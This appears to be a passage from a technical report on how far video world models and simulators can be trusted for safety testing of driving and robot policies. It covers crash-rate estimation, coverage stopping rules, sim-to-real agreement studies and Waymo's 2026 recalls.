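The driving test is easier than a safety test in one respect, because the car's path is fixed in advance and no driving system reacts to the danger as it develops. As in other searches, the tester also doesn't choose what causes the danger. In one clip, the researchers asked for a smaller gap to the vehicle in front, and the model kept that vehicle still while the car kept moving. A tester who wanted the gap to close because of ice could not specify that cause.

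### From a found failure to a crash rate

A successful search shows that a failure can happen in the simulator, but not how often. In the toy-car test, a command sequence counted as dangerous if at least one of 10,000 simulated runs entered the danger zone, so a sequence that fails half the time gets the same label as one that almost never fails.

To get from failures to risk, a tester also needs the exposure, meaning how often a car meets the scene on the road. For scenes that don't overlap, the crash rate per mile is

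R = Σₖ λₖ pₖ,

where λₖ is the number of times per mile that a car meets scene k, and pₖ is the chance that it then crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driving system crashes in 10 of 200 tests of a scene that a car meets once in a million miles. Then p is 0.05, λ is 10⁻⁶, and the scene contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, or one every 20 million miles.

With 10 crashes in 200 tests, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 2.4% to 9%. More tests would narrow that interval but would not improve the estimate of λ. If the car actually meets the scene once in 100,000 miles, the true contribution is 5 × 10⁻⁷, ten times the estimate. An error of that size is easy to make for rare combinations such as a pedestrian on black ice at night, because the road data needed to measure how often they occur are as scarce as the crashes themselves.

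The value of p is meaningful only if the 200 tests vary in the way the scene varies on the road. The sweep over speed and friction, which does not meet this condition, produced 38 collisions in 88 runs, or 43%. Adding friction coefficients of 0.9 and 1.0 would add 22 runs without a collision and lower the figure to 35%, even though the car and the road would be the same. STRIVE's 27.4% likewise measures how well the search works, not how often the planner would crash in traffic.

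A tester can oversample danger and still recover the true rate by weighting each result. If a scene x occurs on the road with probability p(x) and the tester generates it with probability q(x), the estimate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ c(x) p(x)/q(x),

where c(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Say that a pedestrian stumbles into the road in one encounter in 1,000, and the tester makes it happen in half of 1,000 simulated encounters. The car crashes in 100 of them, always after a stumble. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, which gives an estimate of 0.0002, one crash in 5,000 encounters. Corrections of this kind, called importance sampling, are what allowed dense reinforcement learning to speed up testing without distorting the crash rate.

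The searches in learned models don't provide these weights. STRIVE's optimiser arrives at a particular scene with an unknown probability q. The traffic model gives a value for p, but only for traffic as the model has learned it. It learned from data without collisions, so its probabilities are least reliable for the moves that cause collisions.

StressDream has the same difficulty. A search that finds nothing isn't reassuring either, because it explores only one neighbourhood of possible futures. It moves the noise from its starting point by much less than the typical distance between two random draws. Seo and colleagues call it a local refinement.

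### When is a test set large enough?

Generators can produce dangerous scenes indefinitely, so a tester needs a rule for when to stop. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for closed-loop tests in world models and similar simulators. It defines a scenario as a family of runs that share a map, route, starting state, weather and prompt but differ in their random seeds, because a closed-loop scenario isn't a fixed sequence.

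WM-Cov separately counts the conditions the tester requested, those that appeared in the runs, and those for which there is valid evidence. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene without pedestrians, and that run must not count towards rain, night or pedestrians. The same method would suit steered scenes. If an edit is meant to simulate packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, but the car slides as though the coefficient were 0.5, the run is not evidence about packed snow.

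The tester can stop testing a family when recent runs have added almost no new valid coverage or new kinds of valid failure, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small enough. The share of faulty runs must also stay below a limit, and every required condition must be present. The tester sets all the thresholds.

The need for a validity check shows up in data from TeraSim. Cui and colleagues took 1,219 events from its logs, and classed 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid near-failures or other critical events, and 690 as artefacts of the simulation. An emergency stop caused by a gap in the map is an artefact of this kind. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events to keep as evidence:

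| Selection rule | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Picking the riskiest events gave failures that were nearly all alike, while aiming for variety let in artefacts. WM-Cov did well on both variety and artefacts, but its selection rule penalises artefacts using the researchers' labels, so the zero for artefacts in its last column is close to guaranteed. These results depend on the labels. In a check of 141 events, the artefact labels all held up, but labels overall matched only 41% of the time, mainly because of disagreements over what counts as a duplicate.

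Cui and colleagues also applied the accounting to DriveArena, a simulator in which a world model generates the camera images. Of 360 requested runs with two driving systems, 304 completed, made up of 174 of the 180 5-second runs but only 130 of the 180 7.5-second runs. WM-Cov correctly avoids counting the incomplete runs as safe, but leaving them out could still bias the results if simulations fail more often when a scene becomes unusual, which is also when crashes are likely.

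The failure rate in the stopping rule should be estimated from runs drawn at random from the family, not from the events that the selection rule picks. In the TeraSim data, 19% of all events were valid failures, compared with 99% of those that WM-Cov selected.

Random testing takes a lot of computing time when each run is a generated video. If the true failure rate is 5%, a tester needs about 1,800 independent runs to get a 95% confidence interval two percentage points wide. Vista takes one to two minutes on a high-end graphics processor to generate 2.5 seconds of video, so 1,800 clips would take 30 to 60 hours on one processor, and most scenes last longer than one clip. The result would be a failure rate per encounter for one driving system in one family of scenes, and the tester would still have to find out how often cars encounter those scenes.

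## Comparing simulated verdicts with real vehicles and robots

A failure rate measured in a world model is useful only if the same system fails about as often in the same scenes in reality. Several groups have run driving or robot policies both in a world model and on real hardware, then compared the verdicts (the pass, fail or score from each test). Most report good agreement, but they mostly compared ordinary scenes and average scores, and averages can agree even when the world model misses every dangerous case.

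### Correlation, order and single events

The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation r between simulated and real scores, often with one point per policy. It equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever the slope, so r is 1 even for a simulator whose crash rates are all half the real ones.

Other measures check only whether the simulator puts the policies in the right order. Robotics researchers often use the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy i, they look at every policy j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and take the largest real difference in success rate. They then average over the n policies:

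MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| wᵢⱼ,

where R is the real success rate and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator has i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two robots that succeed 80% and 78% of the time hardly matters under this measure, which is sensible for someone choosing a robot. It is much too forgiving for rare crashes. Suppose three versions of a driving system crash in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of encounters, and the simulator reverses their order. The MMRV is then about 0.003, which looks almost perfect, although the simulator has ranked the most dangerous version as the safest.

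Neither measure shows whether the simulator and the real test agree on individual events. Suppose three policies crash in 10, 20 and 30 of 100 scenes staged on a track. In the simulator they also crash in 10, 20 and 30 scenes, but never in the same ones, perhaps because the real crashes happen on slippery roads and the simulated ones at junctions. Then r is 1 and the MMRV is 0, although the simulator reproduced none of the real crashes. A good correlation across policies is therefore not enough for someone who steers a model towards one particular near miss, because they need the simulator and the real test to agree on that event.

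### Six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, published by the carmaker Xiaomi in November 2026, directly compares simulated results with road tests. Six versions of the company's driving policy drove in real vehicles and in closed loop inside a world model that can generate up to seven camera views. The correlation between the two sets of results was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The British company Wayve also reports agreement between its simulator and road tests.

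Xiaomi reports a negative correlation between the simulator and road scores, but also says that the simulator ranked the six versions in the same order as the road tests. Both can be true only if a higher score means better driving in one test and worse driving in the other. For example, a higher simulator score might mean safer driving, while the road score counts dangerous manoeuvres. Xiaomi doesn't explain the negative sign or list each version's scores.

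Six points also leave the strength of the correlation very uncertain. The usual approximation converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Ignoring the sign, r = 0.88 gives z = 1.38, and with n = 6 the 95% interval for z is 1.38 ± 1.13. Converted back, the interval for the size of r runs from 0.24 to 0.99. For late braking it runs from 0.09 to 0.98. Xiaomi would need about 18 versions, with the same correlation, to raise the lower end of the first interval to 0.7.

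Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the six versions as independent samples when all of them come from one company's policy. If each version drove better than the last in every respect, almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly, even one with poor physics. A harder trial would include a version that changes lanes more safely than its predecessor but brakes later.

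It is also unclear how much of the physics the world model supplied. In the simulator that Xiaomi describes for training its policies, a conventional controller and a simple set of vehicle equations determine where the car goes, and the world model generates what the cameras see. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Nvidia's driving world model, OmniDreams, which generates sensor data inside a simulator called AlpaSim that handles traffic and physics separately. If Xiaomi's evaluation has the same design as its training simulator, the agreement with road tests is evidence about the generated images, but not about how well the world model has learned braking. In that case, a tester could set friction in the vehicle equations without steering the world model.

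### Generated images of a recorded drive

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared generated and real images directly in *Beyond the Benchmark*. They recorded 13.2 km of downtown driving and chose 90 four-second events. In half of them, a publicly released planner had failed when they scored its plans against the recording. OmniDreams generated the front-camera view, and the planner made a new plan every 0.53 seconds.

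In a basic check, the human driver's recorded path completed all 90 events in the simulator. Another check compared the planner's plans from real images with its plans from the simulator's versions of the same images. The end points of the plans, four seconds ahead, differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of frames.

This is good evidence that the planner reacts to generated images much as it does to real ones. But the median doesn't show how large the biggest differences are, and the chance of a disagreement grows with each plan in an event. The planner makes about eight plans in four seconds, so if each go-or-stop decision has an independent 1% chance of differing, about 8% of four-second events contain at least one difference.

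More importantly, the check covers only recorded scenes. If a tester adds snow or moves a pedestrian, no real image of the altered scene exists to compare with the generated one. The other road users in these simulations also follow their recorded paths and don't react to the planner. Zhu and colleagues later raised the planner's success rate from 82.2% to 95.2%, but they measured both figures inside the world model.

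They also checked single events, using the world model's closed-loop result as the reference. They took events in which two planners had different outcomes and measured how often a score that takes less compute favoured the planner that succeeded. A score for the whole planned path did so in 43% and 49% of cases in two comparisons, no better than chance. Training on that score raised it from 0.784 to 0.809 but lowered closed-loop success from 84.4% to 78.1%. A score that also carried the car's speed and position over from one plan to the next favoured the successful planner in 73% and 69% of cases. With enough staged events, a tester could run the same check using real outcomes as the reference.

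*Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker comparison. It compares the distributions of quantities such as time-to-collision and peak acceleration in 288 difficult simulated scenes with those in real driving logs. Its method reduced the difference by 85% relative to the best earlier world model. A simulator can match these distributions even if its close calls occur in the wrong scenes. The study also found that showing brake lights and indicators on other vehicles affected the tested planner's driving in a quarter of the scenes, so even a small visual omission may change a verdict.

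### What WorldGym's rankings hide

Robot trials on a tabletop are cheaper and safer than staged car crashes, so researchers can repeat many more of them. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced the system now called WorldGym, which generates video from a robot's actions. A vision-language model then judges whether the robot completed its task. The first version used success rates in LIBERO, an engineered simulator, as the ground truth.

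The researchers tested a policy called OpenVLA, which had helped produce the world model's training data, and then added random noise to its actions. The first row of the table averages the results for the original policy over four groups of tasks, weighting each group equally.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA without noise | 67% | 42% |
| Least noise | 9% | 50% |
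| More noise | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model ranks the three noisy policies correctly, with a correlation of 0.96, but it predicts 50% success for the least noisy one, which really succeeds 9% of the time. Quevedo and colleagues report the original and noisy policies separately. Ranking them together produces an error, because the world model predicts only 42% success for the original policy. The difference between 42% and 50% is within the statistical error, but the original policy's real success rate is 58 percentage points higher than the least noisy policy's, and the world model does not reproduce that gap.

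Quevedo and colleagues think the model is more likely to wrongly predict success when a policy takes unfamiliar actions, which is another instance of the action-coverage problem. In a safety test, a false success is worse than a false failure. This error also favors the policy that behaves least like those in the training data.

The later version, *WorldGym*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, started from images of real robot scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with real success rates, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* cautions that such agreement depends on which policies are compared. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

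The meaning of a correlation also depends on what each point represents. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats 17 WorldGym tasks with three policies inside five world models. It calculates the correlation across the 17 tasks for each policy and across all 51 combinations of policy and task. A high correlation across tasks could mean only that the world model reproduces which tasks are hard, which doesn't help a developer decide which policy is safer. The real success rates came from another group's earlier trials, so this comparison can't match individual simulated attempts with real ones either.

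*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each simulated attempt with a real one. Its benchmark has 2,989 recorded trajectories from eight tasks. A policy acts in the world model from the first frame of a recorded episode, and people check whether the generated episode succeeds or fails as the real one did. They give 3 points for a matching outcome with good video, 2 for a matching outcome with flawed video, 1 for a wrong outcome with good video, and 0 for a wrong outcome with bad video.

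The average of these scores can be misleading, because a model with good video that gets half of the outcomes wrong averages 2, the same as a model with flawed video that gets every outcome right. A safety tester would want the share of wrong outcomes reported separately, split into missed failures and false alarms. Ma and colleagues also excluded real episodes whose outcomes remained ambiguous after people checked them, and some of those may have been the borderline cases that matter most to testers.

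One study compared seven world models. The models that followed the robot's actions faithfully over long episodes predicted real outcomes better than those that produced the most realistic short clips.

### Altered scenes rebuilt on real hardware

The closest study to a real test of edited scenes is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras would see as a two-armed robot moved. They also ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a robot policy.

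In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately over 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. People scored the generated videos by eye.

For altered scenes, the researchers used an image editor to change the first picture from the overhead camera. A version of Veo filled in the other three views, and the policy then acted in the generated scene. Afterwards they rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could on real tables and ran the robots there. They tried four kinds of change with five versions of the policy:

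- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small soft toy, 3–4 inches in size, as a distraction
- a soft toy of 10–12 inches
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep

For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the soft toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. If the correlation rests on only four points, one for each kind of change, its approximate 95% interval is −0.58 to almost 1. The correct order is therefore more persuasive than the correlation. The videos also showed why the policy often failed with unfamiliar objects. When told to pick up a pink brush, for example, it reached for a banana.

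The team also looked for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes containing a hazard and kept those where only running the policy would show whether it acted safely. The paper shows two examples that they repeated with real props. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand near the block. In the other, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The real robot behaved dangerously in both cases, as the simulator had predicted.

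These successes show that an edited, generated scene can reveal a hazard before anyone builds the scene physically. But two confirmed hazards aren't enough to calculate an error rate. The researchers would also need to physically rebuild scenes that the simulator labeled safe, because any hazards it missed would be among them.

The edits also differ from those steering would require. Each changes something visible in the first image, which the model was trained to accept as input. The two hazards came mainly from the policy's choices, and to predict them the model had to do little more than show where the gripper would go. Changing friction affects what happens after contact, where the researchers found problems. In one of their clips, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Their episodes also last only eight seconds.

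### Five levels of evidence

Agreement in one set of scenes may not extend to another, so Oefinger and colleagues propose trusting a world model in stages, with the model required to pass each stage before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | Evidence required | Status of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Not admissible |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different rollouts | Not admissible |
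| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match real behaviour within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and the simulator refuses cases outside them | Valid inside the envelope |
| L3, failure-attributable | A tested method separates the simulator's failures from the policy's | Valid inside the envelope, with failures outside it made visible |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated and real outcomes correlate inside the envelope | Counts as safety evidence |

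The envelope in the table is the operating envelope, the declared range of conditions within which someone has checked the simulator's verdicts.

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips covering eight manoeuvres, and a separate network estimated the car's path in each generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
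|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Same, with more weight on motion (CD-FVD, lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Rollouts that performed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Rollouts ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested duration with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

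Vista's video looked better, but Epona followed commands better on every measure, so visual quality would have been a poor basis for choosing a simulator. Both models passed L1, where random manoeuvres would match the command only one time in eight.

Two models are too few to tell how often visual quality and accuracy in following commands diverge. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because the Vista clips came from an earlier benchmark, while Oefinger and colleagues generated the Epona clips themselves. The path estimator was off by an average of 0.77 m on real video, though that error is much smaller than the gap between the models.

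In the braking example, the 2.2-second stop on dry asphalt lasts longer than Vista's limit in the last row of the table, and the 5.1-second stop on packed snow lasts longer than both models' limits. Both models were also poor at following commands to start or stop. The limit measures only how long a rollout follows the commanded path, not how long its physics stays correct.

### Where a steered scene would stand

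A driving scene made by steering could reach L1 at most today. Vista and Epona passed L1 without edits, but a tester would have to repeat the test with the steering edit applied, because a change meant to lower friction might also weaken the model's response to the brakes.

Steering conflicts with the L2 requirement that a simulator refuse cases outside its training conditions, because testers steer a model to get scenes that its training data lack. A tester could resolve this by checking edits against measurements and declaring only the checked range as the envelope, such as friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7 at speeds up to 20 m/s. Oefinger and colleagues accept measured physical dynamics as a reference at this level, but they did not compare Vista and Epona with such measurements or add a way to refuse unfamiliar input.

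The Xiaomi and Veo results are the kind of evidence that L4 requires, but they don't put those simulators at L4, because a simulator must meet the lower levels first. Without a declared envelope, a tester can't tell whether a good correlation applies to the next scene.

Regulators also ask for evidence that a simulator suits its use. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to demonstrate the tool's scope, its validity for the scenario concerned, and the correlation of its results with physical tests. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of virtual test tools that includes their accuracy and fitness for purpose. Under rules like these, a manufacturer that steers a world model to produce an icy road would have to validate the model for icy roads, even if it had a good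 record on dry ones. Oefinger and colleagues point out that existing methods for assessing simulators assume engineered physics. They write that a 2024 white paper from the engineering association IEEE mentions world models as an emerging technology but sets no criteria for accepting world models' verdicts.

### The missing track experiment

None of these studies changed a physical variable inside a world model, staged the same change in reality and compared the outcomes. The braking example suggests how a team could do it:

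1. **Measure the surfaces.** Find track surfaces with friction coefficients near 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and place a soft dummy pedestrian 30 m ahead of the braking point.
2. **Choose revealing speeds.** By the braking formula, the car can just stop in time from 13.3 m/s at a coefficient of 0.3, from 17.2 m/s at 0.5 and from 20.3 m/s at 0.7. Most runs should be close to these speeds, because almost any simulator will get the easy cases right.
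3. **Predict before driving.** Start the world model from video of the dry track, steer it to the lower friction, and record the predicted stopping distance and whether the car hits the dummy. Fix the size of the edit before the first slippery run.
4. **Drive the real car.** Use the same driving software, speed and distance to the dummy.
5. **Compare each condition.** Report the predicted and real change in stopping distance, the missed collisions and the false alarms.

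The surfaces should look alike, or the team should reproduce their appearance in the generated video. Otherwise the driving software may slow down because a road looks wet, and the team would wrongly attribute the effect to friction.

The team should first feed the world model the brake commands from the real run, which checks the predicted physics without involving the driving software's decisions. It should then let the software drive in closed loop, which checks the final verdict. If the physics match the real run but the verdict does not, the likely cause is the generated images or the software's reaction to them. These checks would supply some of the evidence that L3 requires.

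The comparison needs an engineered simulator set to the measured friction as a control, along with an unedited rollout, a random edit and a text prompt. The simulator will probably predict stopping distance better than steering does. Steering would still be worthwhile if it predicted distance nearly as well as the simulator and predicted the behavior of camera-based software better. If it did neither, a tester would have no reason to use it for friction.

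Stopping distances on the track will vary between runs, even in the same condition. If the friction coefficient varies between 0.27 and 0.33, the stopping distance from 15 m/s varies between about 42 and 35 m. The team therefore needs several stops in each condition. Hidden disturbances also always differ between real runs, so the experiment can test the average effect of lower friction but not how one recorded stop would have changed if only the friction had been lower.

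Estimating how often the simulator misses dangers takes the most runs. The simulator would have to predict about 60 independent real collisions without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of collisions. That is a lot of collisions to stage with dummies, but far fewer than the 1,600 robot trials behind the Veo study.

Before paying for a track test, researchers could run a cheaper experiment with a robot arm. The arm could push the same block across several surfaces that look alike but differ in friction, while a steered world model predicts how far the block slides. The researchers could repeat each push dozens of times and leave some surfaces out when fitting the edit. Success on a table would not validate a model of road traffic, but if the edit failed in this simpler setting, a track test of the same method would hardly be worth the expense.

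## Company simulators and the road record

Self-driving companies already test software inside world models, which they control through conditioning inputs such as a route, a scene layout or a text prompt. Wayve has published a fairly detailed description of how these inputs work in one of its models, but companies have published much less about whether the resulting tests are accurate.

### The Waymo World Model

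In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes for testing its driving software. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Further training enabled the model to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Waymo started from Genie 3 because a model trained only on a fleet's own recordings learns from a limited range of situations, while Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos.

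Engineers control the model in three ways. Driving actions determine where the car goes, so a tester can replay a recorded drive along a different route to see, for instance, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. A scene layout sets the roads, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users. Text changes the weather or time of day, or describes a whole new scene. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

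Waymo reports that its replays, which it calls counterfactual, stay realistic on routes where older methods fail. Those methods reconstruct a scene from recorded images, and the cameras didn't record parts of it. But realism is a weak test of a counterfactual, because a model given only the start of a recording can leave out a car that emerged later, as Zhang and colleagues found in CARLA. Waymo doesn't explain how much of the original recording its model receives, and the announcement contains no measurements of how accurately the model responds to any of the three controls.

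### How a control enters GAIA-2

Wayve has published much more about GAIA-2, its world model from March 2025. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 8.4 billion parameters that generates video for up to five cameras at once. Like most such generators, it works by removing noise from compressed video. Its encoder shrinks each camera's video by a factor of 384, so 24 frames become about 81,000 numbers.

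| Control | What the tester supplies | How it enters the network |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own motion | Speed and curvature of its path | Adaptive layer norm |
| Other road users | Boxes giving position, size, heading and type | Cross-attention |
| Conditions | Weather, time of day, country, lanes, speed limit, traffic lights | Cross-attention |
| External embeddings | Numbers from another network that summarise a picture, a text or a driving scenario | Cross-attention |
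| Cameras and timing | Lens, mounting position, time of each frame | Added to the tokens |

Adaptive layer norm rescales a token's numbers by an amount that depends on the control. In its usual form, the new activation is

h′ = (1 + γ(a)) · norm(h) + β(a),

where norm(h) is the old activation h shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and γ and β are learned functions of the action a. GAIA-2 does this in all 22 of its transformer blocks. The car's motion affects every part of the picture, and Russell and colleagues found that the model followed actions more accurately this way than through cross-attention.

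Cross-attention calculates how relevant each control is to each token, then adds a mixture of the controls to the token, weighted by relevance. This suits local controls, such as a box around a pedestrian, because the box can have more weight for tokens in that part of the picture than for other tokens.

The term β(a) resembles a steering edit, since both add a vector to the activations. But GAIA-2 learned γ, β and all its later layers together, from recordings in which the video matched the stated speed, while a steering edit adds a vector that was not used in training. A conditioning input can still cause problems if the tester asks for a combination missing from the recordings, such as a pedestrian on a motorway in front of a very fast car.

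The external embeddings are the closest GAIA-2 comes to an editable internal state. One kind comes from CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same numerical form, so a tester can replace an example image with a description. The other comes from a private Wayve model that summarises the car's actions, the road layout and the other road users. A tester could try to change this summary along a direction that represents a variable such as traffic speed before passing it to GAIA-2. GAIA-2 learned to take these summaries as input, but the private model might never produce the altered one, which is the off-manifold problem in a different network.

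Russell and colleagues also hid some of the box details at random during training, so the model can fill in whatever a tester leaves out. If the tester gives a pedestrian's position but not the heading, GAIA-2 generates a plausible heading. A safety test may need an implausible one, which the tester should then specify.

None of these controls sets friction. A tester can ask for snow, but GAIA-2 takes the car's speed as an input, so, as with Vista, the tester must already know how the car moves. In the braking example, if the input speed falls by 6.9 m/s every second, the video should show the car stopping after 16.4 m whether the weather is set to sunny or snowy. For a closed-loop test on snow, the tester could set friction in separate vehicle equations, like those in Xiaomi's training simulator.

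### Wayve's claims for GAIA-3

GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. According to *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), it has 15 billion parameters and was trained on ten times as much data as GAIA-2. Wayve designed it for testing driving software. It can generate safety-critical "what-if" scenes, show the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle, and vary a scene's appearance to check whether the software still works.

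Wayve also claims that early studies found close agreement between GAIA-3 tests and real driving, and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold. EVMagz attributes the first claim to early internal tests. Neither account gives the number of drives, the measure of agreement or the reason for rejecting a test. A fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, which would mean very different things for a tester. A lower rejection rate also doesn't show that the accepted tests give correct results.

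Outsiders can therefore examine GAIA-2's architecture and training method, but not GAIA-3's main safety claims. Even Xiaomi's road comparison, which doesn't explain its negative correlations, at least gives the number of software versions. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to find out whether models like GAIA-3 are suitable for formal safety evaluation. That seems the right question, and the project suggests that Wayve doesn't consider it settled.

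### Has any company reported steering?

Other recent systems also use outside controls. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter driving model that a tester controls through explicit trajectories and scene conditions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) describes the predecessor of the version that Xiaomi compared with road tests. This earlier model combines a generator with a reconstruction of the recorded scene, whose fixed geometry helps stop the generated video from drifting. *Apollo World* (2026) generates lidar data and images for ordinary and fisheye cameras, in scenes that respond to the car's actions. In robotics, Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents a model that takes robot commands.

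Neither these accounts nor those of Waymo's and Wayve's models describe a safety test made by directly editing a physical variable in a model's internal state. Companies publish little about their internal methods, so some may have tried this without reporting it.

Companies may also have less reason to try steering than outside researchers do. A company that trains its own world model can add an input for a variable it cares about and train the model to use it. In the disc experiment, entering a new velocity through the ordinary input worked better than editing the internal state. Friction is harder because the company would need recordings labelled with road friction, but it would also need such labels to find and check a steering direction.

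Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research and policy, concludes in a policy brief that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Waymo uses a world model and also operates thousands of driverless cars, so its road record might seem to offer a simpler check.

### The 2026 recalls

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The event took place in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. Waymo described this as a defect in 3,791 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Those are the vehicles equipped with the driving system, and the report lists only this one event.

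Waymo first restricted where and when its cars drove, using weather rules and map changes. It was still developing a permanent fix when the regulator acknowledged the recall on 11 May. Later that month, according to SFist (2026), the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas.

The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. None of the events caused a collision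 or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

Waymo updated the software on all of its driverless vehicles by 29 June, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets and recalled 4,488 vehicles, though it did not yet have a final remedy.

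These incidents don't show whether the June update helped. Judging that would require the number of events per freeway mile in each period, and Waymo mentions other events in its June form besides the 13 it lists. The update could have reduced the rate considerably and still left 11 incidents.

A second recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November.

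Hardly any of this depends on a hidden physical variable. To find the flood defect, a simulator needs to show a flooded lane on a fast road and record whether the car stops before reaching it. That doesn't require realistic water physics. To find the construction defects, it needs believable signs, cones and traffic. Conditioning inputs should be able to produce these scenes. Water depth is a partial exception, because shallow and deep water can look alike and a good test should include both.

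### Two readings of the record

Waymo's generated scenes may have missed ordinary hazards such as flooded roads and roadworks, which are far more common than tornadoes and elephants. Waymo had demonstrated a simulated flood just over two months before the San Antonio event. The construction-zone problem also returned after a software fix, and an earlier problem with cars passing school buses apparently did too. The regulator is investigating whether a 2025 update failed to stop the school bus violations, since most of them came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

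The record might also have been worse without simulation. Simulated tests may have contributed to Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes by catching faults before release. But the crash record reflects everything Waymo does, including road tests, mapping and remote assistance, so it doesn't show how much the world model contributed.

The recalls can't show which of these readings is right because they reveal only the faults that reached the road. Suppose one software version has 200 faults and simulation finds 190 of them, while another version has ten faults and simulation finds none. Ten faults reach the road in both cases, so the recall records would look the same, although the simulator was very useful for the first version and useless for the second.

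The recalls don't show that the simulator was wrong either. The two recall reports don't mention simulation, so it is unclear whether Waymo had tested these scenes. The February flood was in a cul-de-sac, while the defect involved faster roads. Even if Waymo had simulated the right scene, the simulated car might have stopped when the real one would not, or the simulated car might have failed and Waymo might have underestimated the risk. The announcement doesn't establish that Waymo used the world model in approving the software that was on the road in April.

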